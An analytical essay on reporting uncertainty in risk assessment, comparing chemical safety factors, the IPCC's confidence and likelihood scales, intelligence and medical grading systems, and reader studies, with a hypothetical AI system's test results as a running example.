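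This can also push companies towards less-studied options. Manufacturers that wanted to remove bisphenol A, a well-studied chemical, from their products replaced it with similar chemicals that nobody had officially assessed. An EPA evaluation of printing paper found that the switch may have increased the risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that systems for certain sensitive uses are high-risk, but lets a provider opt out if it judges that its own system poses no significant risk. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance gives a method for calculating risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn that AI companies could similarly take advantage of this through "risk hacking", choosing whichever interpretation gives them a lower classification.

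One way to get a low risk score is to estimate the probability of harm from its observed frequency. If the company's data contain no harm, the estimate is zero, and so is the risk. The less data the company collects, the more likely this becomes. A single trial without harm is enough to produce a zero, though with no trials the frequency is undefined. Another way is to choose an event with a low probability. A chatbot that causes harm once in a million conversations on average has a 0.0001% chance of causing harm in any one conversation, but a 63% chance of causing harm at least once in a year if it holds a million conversations that year.

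Gasiola and colleagues think no single interpretation of probability suits every case, and they advise requiring estimates under several. Applied to three systems that have never failed a trial, their advice would produce figures like these:

| Estimate of the failure rate | 10 trials | 300 trials (B) | 30,000 trials (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | 0.17% | 0.002% |
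| Mean, uniform prior | 8.3% | 0.33% | 0.003% |
| 95% upper bound | 24% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

A company that could report only the first row would have no reason to go beyond ten trials, because more trials could not improve its score and might worsen it. The other rows show how little testing it has done. Somebody still has to choose between the rows, as with Stirling's several answers, but now the regulator chooses instead of the company. Gasiola and colleagues also read the Act as considering severity before probability, much as the car industry's new table does, which limits how far a convenient probability estimate can lower a classification.

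A penalty for ignorance gives people a reason to collect the missing data. The EPA's 1993 paper says scientists could justify an extra factor for an incomplete set of data partly "as an incentive to others to generate the appropriate data". In the chemical example, the tenfold factor for a short study lowers the limit from 35 milligrams a day to 3.5. A lifetime study would raise the limit if it found a safe dose for rats above 5 milligrams per kilogram, a tenth of the dose in the short study. Without the factor, a lifetime study would be much more likely to lower the limit than to raise it.

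According to the National Academies appendix, scientists had put far more money and attention into theories that would lower estimates of chemical risk than into theories that would raise them. Regulators who start from a cautious figure therefore benefit from an existing motive to fund research that might lower it, whereas few people have a reason to fund the study that would correct a low one.

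### Informative tests or merely more tests

A penalty encourages useful research only if it takes useful research to remove it. The EPA's factor for a short study meets this condition, because one good lifetime study would remove it but ten more 90-day studies would not. The banks' margin works similarly, since each part of it corresponds to a particular weakness.

An upper bound calculated from the number of trials has no such safeguard. Any clean trial lowers it, including one that repeats an easy question. Suppose System B recommends drug doses, and children account for 10% of its real patients, but all 300 of its trials involved adults. Its developer can run either 30,000 more trials on adult cases or 100 on children's cases. If none of the new trials fails, the mean failure rate changes as follows:

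| Extra trials | All trials pooled | Adults and children estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 5.3% |
| 30,000 on adults | 0.003% | 5.0% |
| 100 on children | 0.25% | 0.40% |

The last column uses the uniform prior for each group, then weights adults at 90% and children at 10%. The 5.3% comes almost entirely from the prior's starting value of 50% for children, so it shows which group we know little about but is not a finding about the system. The pooled score falls a hundredfold after the tests that reveal almost nothing about children, but only by a quarter after the tests that reveal the most about them. A developer who wanted the best pooled score would therefore wrongly choose the first set of tests.

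Some cautious rules discourage testing. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that if an agency bases its estimate on the most sensitive species tested, the exaggeration increases with the number of species. A company that tests another species can't improve its score and may worsen it. The same would happen if an assessor rated an AI system on its worst result across all the tests its developer chose to run. The assessor could remove the advantage of skipping a test by fixing the list of tests in advance and giving any skipped test the worst grade.

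A second appendix to the National Academies review argued against the case for cautious assumptions. It called debate over which assumption to use a poor substitute for finding the research that would make such assumptions unnecessary. A penalty for a named gap partly answers that criticism, because it shows a developer which study to run. But it can do this only for gaps that somebody has put on the list.

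## What happens when confidence is reported separately?

An assessor who describes the evidence in a separate statement can mention any weakness, even one that nobody listed in advance, without changing the best estimate. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its authors grade thousands of findings in separate teams, so they need common rules.

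### The IPCC's two scales

In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask each author team to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high. The team then combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Better evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no fixed conversion, so two teams could reasonably give different levels to a finding with medium evidence and high agreement. Each team has to explain its judgement in the chapter.

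Ten studies that agree because they share a flawed dataset are little better than one. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore treat evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines of good research.

A separate scale gives fixed meanings to words for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
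| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Authors should choose the most informative wording. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, which would be the same mistake as giving every unmeasured danger a probability of 50%.

The choice of scale depends on how much the authors know:

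| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
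| A probability | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

In the last two cases, the authors should have high or very high confidence in the figures, and can then omit the confidence level. So "likely" without a stated confidence level in an IPCC report means that the outcome is likely and that the authors have good evidence for saying so.

These criteria are stricter than those used in the two-part report on System B, which gave a mean failure rate of 0.33% and added that the evidence was weak. An assessor who followed the IPCC's criteria and thought 300 trials too few would state low confidence and omit the probability. This avoids false precision but leaves readers without a figure for calculating expected harm.

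### A finding from the Sixth Assessment Report

The physical-science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. It gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C with high confidence, and a very likely range from 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

There is at least a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.5°C and 4°C, and at least a 90% chance that it lies between 2°C and 5°C. According to *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique of the system, earlier assessments relied mainly on climate models to estimate sensitivity. The sixth assessment also used the physics of individual processes, temperature measurements and evidence about ancient climates. Each source has weaknesses. The temperature measurements are direct but cover a short period, and scientists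 are unsure how much airborne particles have masked the warming. The evidence from ancient climates depends on uncertain reconstructions.

Several of these sources agreed that very low values were implausible, which justified high confidence in the lower limit. The authors could not rule out values above 5°C, so they gave the upper limit only medium confidence. That medium rating stretches the criteria, which call for high or very high confidence before authors assign a probability. But another paragraph of the guidance lets authors omit the confidence level only when it is high or very high, which implies that they can give a probability with lower confidence if they state the level.

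Separate confidence levels show that the evidence is weaker at the top of the range than at the bottom, whereas a combined score might have reported only 5°C. They can also record progress when the range stays the same. The assessments of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013 all gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, although far more research supported it in 2013.

### From loose wording to common rules

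In the IPCC's first two assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance for the third assessment, published in 2001. For the fourth assessment, published in 2007, the guidance attached odds to the confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. This made confidence hard to tell apart from likelihood. The three working groups could also choose different approaches.

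The fourth assessment also contained embarrassing errors. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* notes that it gave 2035 instead of 2350 as the date by which Himalayan glaciers could disappear. In 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence. Others had reached high confidence by making statements so vague that they were difficult to refute. The council recommended that every working group rate its level of understanding in words and give probabilities only when it had enough evidence.

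The 2010 guidance followed much of this advice. It removed the odds from the confidence scale and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. It also warned them against findings so general that they lose their meaning.

The IPCC kept the same guidance for the sixth assessment, partly because authors were familiar with it. Work on the seventh has begun under the same rules. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop in February, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The workshop's organisers wrote the briefing, and the IPCC has not endorsed it. The organisers suggest that methods from medicine could supplement the existing rules. They reserve confidence ratings for human authors, citing research that found general-purpose language models overconfident.

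The workshop's recommendations will guide the writing of the seventh assessment (IPCC, 2026). One candidate is to base confidence statements about the effects of climate policies on systematic reviews, as Miersch, Lamb and colleagues propose in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. Their co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. There may be time to adopt such changes, because governments had still not agreed on a timetable for the assessment as of 4 December 2026 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

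### How authors use the scales

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) examined three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. He counted the uncertainty terms in the chapters and in the far more widely read summaries for policymakers. He also interviewed 14 people, including authors from two of the reports and officials who trained authors.

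The summaries of the fourth assessment contained an average of 4.3 uncertainty terms per page, while the two special reports from 2019 contained about 11. Confidence levels made up 94% of the terms in the summary on land and 98.5% in the summary on oceans and ice. The authors attributed this partly to the reports' subjects. Physical scientists often have models that produce probabilities, whereas researchers who study social effects usually don't.

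Low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. One recalled asking why a low-confidence finding should be in the summary at all.

Separate confidence statements can't warn a summary's readers about ignorance if the summary only has room for well-supported findings. Such a summary leaves out low-confidence findings, which would have raised a combined score. Ocean scientists searched about 3,000 pages of the sixth assessment's reports and found 219 major gaps in knowledge about the deep ocean. They argued that the emphasis on higher-certainty findings hides potentially significant risks.

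The guidance allows exceptions for areas of major concern, and the sixth assessment made one for sea level. It put the likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand the collapse of ice sheets poorly. A coastal planner can use that warning even though it gives no probability.

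Authors also disagreed about what the scales mean. Most of those Janzwood interviewed treated likelihood as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence as a judgement about whether to believe that output. One author used the two interchangeably, so "very likely" and "very confident" expressed the same degree of trust. Someone who combines findings from both kinds of author will misread some of them.

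One team considered its glacier models too simple for a hundred-year forecast, so it reported the result with medium confidence instead of a likelihood. A team member admitted that they had not done this consistently and were not sure they always should. Other inconsistencies came from haste. Authors sometimes wrote "likely" in its everyday sense by mistake, and some added uncertainty terms only after they had finished the text.

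The interviews are better evidence that such confusion exists than of how common it is. Only two of the 14 people had worked on an earlier report by the physical-science group, whose authors use likelihood most.

### Why a wider range earns more confidence

The InterAcademy Council had noticed that vague statements could earn high confidence, and the same is true of vague probabilities. For example, the Fifth Assessment Report judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to exceed 6°C (medium confidence).

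If there is at least a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, the chance that it exceeds 6°C can be at most about a third. The finding about the 1.5°C to 4.5°C range had high confidence, so this limit should too. The authors therefore had medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C was below a tenth and high confidence that it was below a third. The two statements are compatible because the second claims less, but they show that a team can raise its confidence without new research by widening the range.

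An assessor of System B could do the same. Suppose the question is whether B fails on more than 0.5% of requests:

| What the assessor allows for | Chance that B's failure rate exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Only the uniform prior | 22% |
| Either the uniform or the Jeffreys prior | 8% to 22% |
| Either prior, and up to a 20% chance that the trials don't resemble real use | 8% to 38% |
| Anything at all | 0% to 100% |

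(The third row assumes that B would fail on 10% of real requests if the trials were unrepresentative.) All the ranges are based on the same 300 trials, but each is more likely to be right than the one above it. The last is indisputable but useless. If one assessor reports "8% to 22%, medium confidence" and another reports "8% to 38%, high confidence", they may agree about everything. A reader who compares only the confidence levels will wrongly conclude that the second assessor had better evidence.

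In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), the philosophers and decision theorists Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defend a way to make this trade-off explicit, which they first proposed for the IPCC in 2017. Assessors collect the probability distributions they take seriously and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible ones form a small set, which gives a narrow range of probabilities at, say, medium confidence. Adding the next most plausible gives a larger set and a wider range at high confidence. Findings from the same nested sets cannot contradict one another, so editors could use the sets to check a report for consistency. Hill has also developed a theory of how to make decisions with such sets.

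*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that authors could rarely do this. For most climate quantities, nobody has produced even one probability distribution that combines all the evidence, let alone a full collection. There is also no accepted way to rank distributions that rest on different priors or assumptions. The paper also argues that if all the distributions draw on the same evidence, a confidence level attached to one set cannot measure the amount of evidence.

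Bradley and colleagues reply that they never required a particular procedure for judging confidence, and that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its sixth assessment. They say people oppose trading precision for confidence because of an overzealous Bayesianism, the view that rational people should always be able to express their uncertainty as probabilities.

The practical objection is strong, since few author teams have the time or data to build nested sets. But the trade-off arises whenever somebody chooses how wide a range to report, whether or not they use nested sets. The last objection is right that "confidence" is ambiguous. It can describe the evidence, which for B is always 300 trials, or how safely a particular claim follows from that evidence, which depends on how specific the claim is. An assessor can avoid the confusion by stating the exact claim that a confidence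 level applies to, and by choosing the claim's range or threshold before judging the evidence.

### Two sentences in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts also separate likelihood from confidence, under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. They must state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement, given their sources, reasoning and understanding of the subject. The directive bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

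The rule helps prevent readers from mistaking low confidence for low probability. If an analyst writes "we have low confidence that an attack is likely", a reader may conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst means that one is probably coming but the sources are poor. A report on System B that followed the directive might read: "B's failure rate is likely below 0.5%. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on only 300 trials."

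Unlike the IPCC's criteria, the directive lets analysts give a likelihood even when their confidence is low, so it comes closer to reporting the two separately. A policymaker who has to act soon gets an estimate as well as a warning about its basis. However, people may repeat the estimate without the warning.

The separation is also hard to maintain in public. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency said in a single sentence that it assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. "More likely than" is a comparison, not one of the directive's standard terms, so the sentence may not have broken the rule. But readers still had to work out that the agency leaned towards a research-related origin while regarding the evidence as weak.

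Intelligence reports and IPCC climate reports define the same probability terms differently. In intelligence reports, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. In IPCC reports, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. An 85% probability is therefore "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in an IPCC report. Risk ratings that use these terms should include the numbers beside them.

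### Certainty and recommendations in medicine

Doctors have to choose treatments even when the research is poor. Many medical organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). It rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately labels each recommendation as strong or weak.

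Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for particular weaknesses. The IPCC workshop briefing lists the five that they usually consider, and each has an equivalent in tests of an AI system:

| Weakness | Equivalent for System B |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The people marking B's answers work for its developer |
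| Inconsistency | Two laboratories find very different failure rates |
| Indirectness | The trials involved adults, but many real patients are children |
| Imprecision | There were only 300 trials |
| Publication bias | The developer released only its favourable results |

A reader can see from the reasons for a low rating which study would improve it. The chemical safety factors also have this advantage, but GRADE leaves the estimated treatment effect unchanged.

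GRADE also addresses the trade-off between confidence and precision by rating how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies within a chosen range or on one side of a chosen threshold. Stating the threshold makes ratings comparable. Reviewers might have high certainty that a drug does some good but low certainty that it does enough good to justify its side effects. Likewise, 300 trials without a failure are much stronger evidence that B fails on fewer than 2% of requests than that it fails on fewer than 0.5%.

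A reader can still count ignorance twice. When reviewers lower a small study's confidence rating for imprecision, the reader may respond by widening the study's range of possible effects, even though that range already reflects the imprecision.

The strength of a recommendation depends not only on the certainty of the evidence but also on the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values and cost. In 2006, for example, a WHO panel strongly recommended giving the antiviral drug oseltamivir to patients with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The disease killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and the drug's side effects were mild by comparison. The panel could therefore justify urgent action without exaggerating the drug's estimated benefit.

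Committees can abuse this freedom by issuing strong recommendations on weak evidence. Paul Alexander and colleagues reported in 2014 that more than half of the strong recommendations in the WHO guidelines they reviewed rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these addressed emergencies like bird flu, but GRADE's designers intended strong recommendations on such evidence to be exceptions. A separate certainty rating at least lets outsiders count them, which they could not do if committees had built their doubts into a single grade.

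### International assessments of AI

AI's closest counterpart to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads and more than 100 experts contribute to. The 2026 edition uses prose to describe the evidence for each risk and the main gaps in it, and appears to have no equivalent of the IPCC's scales. Prose can explain a gap better than a grade can, but it is less useful for comparing risks. Without a shared definition, "limited evidence" may not mean the same thing in a chapter on cyberattacks as in one on biological weapons.

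The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly asked the panel's 40 members for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's own. It did not tell them how to grade their evidence.

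## How should a decision use a separate confidence statement, and do readers use it?

A two-part report on System B gives a company a failure rate of about 0.33% and a statement that the evidence for it is weak. The statement about the evidence is useful only if it can change what the company does. Decision theorists have proposed rules for using such statements, and psychologists have tested whether people respond to them.

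### Higher stakes, wider ranges

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), looked for a decision rule that could use the IPCC's findings, which often combine a range of probabilities with a level of confidence. Expected-utility theory requires a single probability and maxmin can work with a range, but neither uses the confidence level. The smooth rule requires a numerical weight for every possible probability, whereas the IPCC only ranks confidence from very low to very high. They chose a rule that Hill had published in 2013, which requires only a ranking.

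Hill's rule uses nested sets of probabilities, with the best estimates in the smallest set and more confidence in the wider ones. Higher stakes require more confidence, and the decision-maker uses the smallest set that provides it. The decision-maker then compares the options across that set, using a rule such as maxmin.

Suppose a company accepts only systems that fail on fewer than 0.5% of requests. Upper bounds can stand in for the nested sets:

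| Stakes | Figure to compare with 0.5% | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mean | 0.33%, pass | 0.34%, pass |
| Moderate | 75% upper bound | 0.46%, pass | 0.36%, pass |
| High | 95% upper bound | 0.99%, fail | 0.39%, pass |
| Very high | 99% upper bound | 1.52%, fail | 0.42%, pass |

There is a 22% chance that B's true rate is above the limit, so B fails if the company requires more than about 78% confidence that the rate is within it. As in the earlier comparison of a video-game assistant with a drug-dose calculator, the stakes change the decision without changing B's score.

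Expected utility and maxmin don't allow more caution just because the stakes are higher. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Each carries a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome, an accident in one case and a fine in the other. If the accident were 100,000 times worse than the fine, and the plant's benefits 100,000 times greater than those of a free ride, both rules would recommend the same choice in the two cases, while Hill's rule would allow more caution about the plant.

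A defender of expected utility would reply that the calculation already includes the larger harm, and that refusing the plant also gives up a benefit 100,000 times larger. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, takes this view on climate policy and advises people to do their best with the probabilities they have. Hill's rule also has some of the difficulties of maxmin, which is a special case of it.

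The stakes are also hard to measure. A supplier that installs B in 1,000 clinics one at a time could treat each installation as a minor decision and never require much confidence, even though the installations together could harm many patients. The supplier should judge the stakes of the whole programme, but Hill's rule doesn't define what counts as one decision.

### Who decides how much confidence is enough

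In Hill's rule, scientists supply the sets of probabilities. The stakes depend on how much people value the possible outcomes, and a separate "cautiousness coefficient" converts the stakes into a required level of confidence. Bradley and colleagues argue that both the values and the coefficient should come from the people the decision affects, because scientists have no special expertise in either.

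An assessor who publishes only B's 95% upper bound, or only the mean, makes this choice for every reader. The developer is also poorly placed to choose, because it gains from a release while much of the harm falls on other people.

Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report some findings at more than one level of confidence. For example, it could say with medium confidence that the chance of climate sensitivity above 6°C is less than 10%, and with high confidence that the chance is less than 20%. The 20% figure is illustrative; it fits the published findings but does not follow from them. Bradley and colleagues found no such pairs in the IPCC's reports. They also suggest that policymakers say at the start which levels of confidence they need.

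This works only if writers and readers mean the same thing by "high confidence", and Bradley and colleagues concede that no common scale exists. The percentages in the table for B depend on the uniform prior and on the assumption that the trials resemble real use, even though they look more exact than a verbal label.

### What more testing is worth

Besides accepting or rejecting B, the company can test it further. The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before deciding, and a single score can hide it.

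Suppose that releasing a system brings a gain of 1 if its failure rate is below 0.5% and a loss of 3 if it is above. Not releasing it brings 0. For B, the expected value of an immediate release is:

0.78 × 1 − 0.22 × 3 = about 0.12

If the company could learn B's true failure rate first, it would release B in the 78% of cases where the rate is below the limit and avoid the loss in the rest. That is worth 0.78, so perfect information would add about 0.66. The same calculation gives very different results for C and for the system with 268 failures in 30,000 trials, whose 95% upper bound is the same as B's:

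| System | Chance that the rate is above 0.5% | Release now | Learn the true rate first | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22% | 0.12 | 0.78 | Test |
| C | about 0.001% | almost 1 | almost 1 | Release |
| 268 failures in 30,000 | almost 100% | almost −3 | almost 0 | Repair or reject |

B and C have nearly the same mean, but testing is useful for B and almost useless for C. B and the third system have the same upper bound, but more trials would only confirm that the third system fails too often. Neither the mean nor the upper bound alone is enough to choose the best course for all three systems, but the two together are enough in this example.

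Running 300 more trials of B would provide about half the value of perfect information. B has a 50% chance of no failures in those trials, and releasing it would then be worth about 0.80. It has a 25% chance of exactly one failure, and releasing it would then be worth about 0.21. After two or more failures, the company should not release B. Running the trials first is therefore worth 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.21, or about 0.45, compared with 0.12 for releasing B immediately. The trials are worth running if their cost, including the cost of delay, is less than about a third of the gain from a successful release.

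The result depends on the prior, but both priors used so far lead to the same advice. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that B is above the limit falls to 8%. Immediate release is then worth about 0.67 and perfect information adds about 0.25, so testing is still worthwhile if it is cheap.

This calculation can include Hill's rule. Releasing B is worthwhile only if its chance of exceeding the limit is below 25%. Earlier, one assessor put that chance at 8% to 22% with medium confidence, and another put it at 8% to 38% with high confidence. Releasing B is worth about 0.12 at the top of the first range and about −0.5 at the top of the second. A company that judged each option by its worst case would therefore release B if medium confidence were enough, and otherwise wait.

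### Belief and plausibility

These calculations start from probabilities, which are hard to defend for events with no track record. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking about the evidence on each side as well. "P(doom)" is a popular term for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

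Lohn uses two measures from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown:

- The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star.
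- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have none.
- A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides of the die that the person has not seen. If they saw all six, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

An expert's view can be written as three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The 25% could represent quite different views:

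| What an expert might mean by 25% | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complete and mostly against | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| There is hardly any evidence either way | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| There is some evidence for and none against | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first and second numbers. In the third row, the expert says "probability" but means belief.

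Lohn also shows that the two groups could be equally certain of catastrophe. If both put that certainty at 0.0005, the sceptics could reach 0.1% by being about 50% certain that catastrophe won't happen, while the concerned group could reach 25% by being almost entirely ignorant. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is. Their actual reasoning suggests that they disagreed about more than this. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

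The method becomes less reliable when an analyst combines experts. Suppose one says 15% and another says 20%. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32%, higher than either figure. If both are certain that the rest counts against the event, the most common formula, Dempster's rule, gives about 4%, lower than either. Another formula, Yager's rule, treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% with a plausibility of 32%. These formulas are for experts with independent evidence. When experts have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and would give about 17% if neither expert admitted any ignorance. He calls the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming.

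A claim that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but a policymaker who acted on plausibility alone would give every unexamined danger the top rating, just as a worst-case default does. Acting on belief alone has the opposite problem, because belief in an uninvestigated claim is zero.

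The brief recommends a modest change that avoids most of these problems. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. The answers would show whether 25% means "we have studied this and it is unlikely" or "we hardly know anything".

### How officials respond to confidence statements

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines three separate questions: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the assessment could change with more study. The last question is closely related to the value of information.

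Two decisions by American presidents illustrate the difference. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was a military nuclear facility, but they could not find the other parts of a weapons programme. CIA director Michael Hayden therefore told President Bush that he had low confidence that such a programme existed. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting would do little harm, and more information could be gathered.

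During the search for Osama bin Laden, officials gave different probabilities that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, including 60% and 95%. President Obama first asked for more information, but by the spring of 2011 analysts had run out of practical ways to get it, and the occupants might leave or discover that they were being watched. With little to gain from further delay, he ordered the raid, even though the evidence was weaker and opinions differed more than in the al-Kibar case.

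Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington to test whether officials make these distinctions. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, for example giving the chance that the hostages were in a compound as either 60% or 75%. They also varied three plain statements about the reliability of the evidence, disagreement among the analysts, and whether further investigation could substantially change the assessment.

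All three statements mattered. Disagreement and the prospect of new information each had a statistically significant effect on support for action, and the reliability of the evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The prospect of new information had its largest effect on the choice between acting and waiting, as the theory recommends. These are the average levels of agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first:

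| | Assessment could change substantially | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials were least willing to wait when analysts agreed and had little more to learn. When analysts disagreed, the officials wanted to wait even if further study was unlikely to help. The increase from 4.31 to 5.01 is about 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this pattern as a sensible two-step rule. But if new information cannot resolve a disagreement, delay may bring no benefit. The result therefore also supports the worry that people will use a caveat as a reason for inaction.

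A second experiment suggests that a single confidence grade loses information. A thousand people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on the three questions. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and the differences varied consistently from one forecast to another. For B, an assessor could replace "low confidence" with three statements: there were only 300 trials, reasonable priors give a mean between 0.17% and 0.33%, and another 300 trials could change the decision.

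The first experiment is good evidence that professionals can use a confidence statement when shown one. But the scenarios were short and the statements took up much of the text, so a busy official reading a long report could still miss such a statement.

### Words that readers misjudge

A confidence statement also has to mean the same to its readers as to its writer. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 2014 with the IPCC's terms for likelihood. According to the Food and Environment Reporting Network's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of about 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended. Most read high probabilities as lower than intended and low probabilities as higher. When the researchers gave the numbers along with the terms, the share who understood correctly rose to 40%.

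In later advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended giving numerical ranges with the likelihood terms and letting authors narrow the ranges, for example to "Likely (65%–75%)". The numbers help, but most people in the 2014 study still misread the terms. The study tested words for likelihood, so it doesn't show how well people understand "low confidence", which has no numerical definition to print beside it.

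Some readers don't notice whether a figure has a range. In *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1994) recruited 272 people through a university newspaper in Oregon to read invented news stories about a cancer risk. Some stories gave a single estimate, such as one in 1,000, while others added that the true risk could be much lower or even zero. Among readers who said the government had stated the risk, 58.5% of those whose story gave a single estimate thought the government had given a range. Between 17% and 29% of those whose story mentioned uncertainty thought the government had given a single number. The researchers concluded that their wording had failed to make the difference clear, and they used simpler text and graphics in the next study.

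### Whether admitting ignorance costs trust

Assessors sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995) reports three studies, with 180 to 272 people each, in which some readers seemed to take a range of risk estimates as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of incompetence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a later re-analysis, which found that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

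Larger experiments have since found that the format matters. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested 4,249 people in four online experiments on topics such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some participants read a figure alone, some read it with a numerical range, and others read it with a caveat that it could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations:

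| Compared with a figure alone | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

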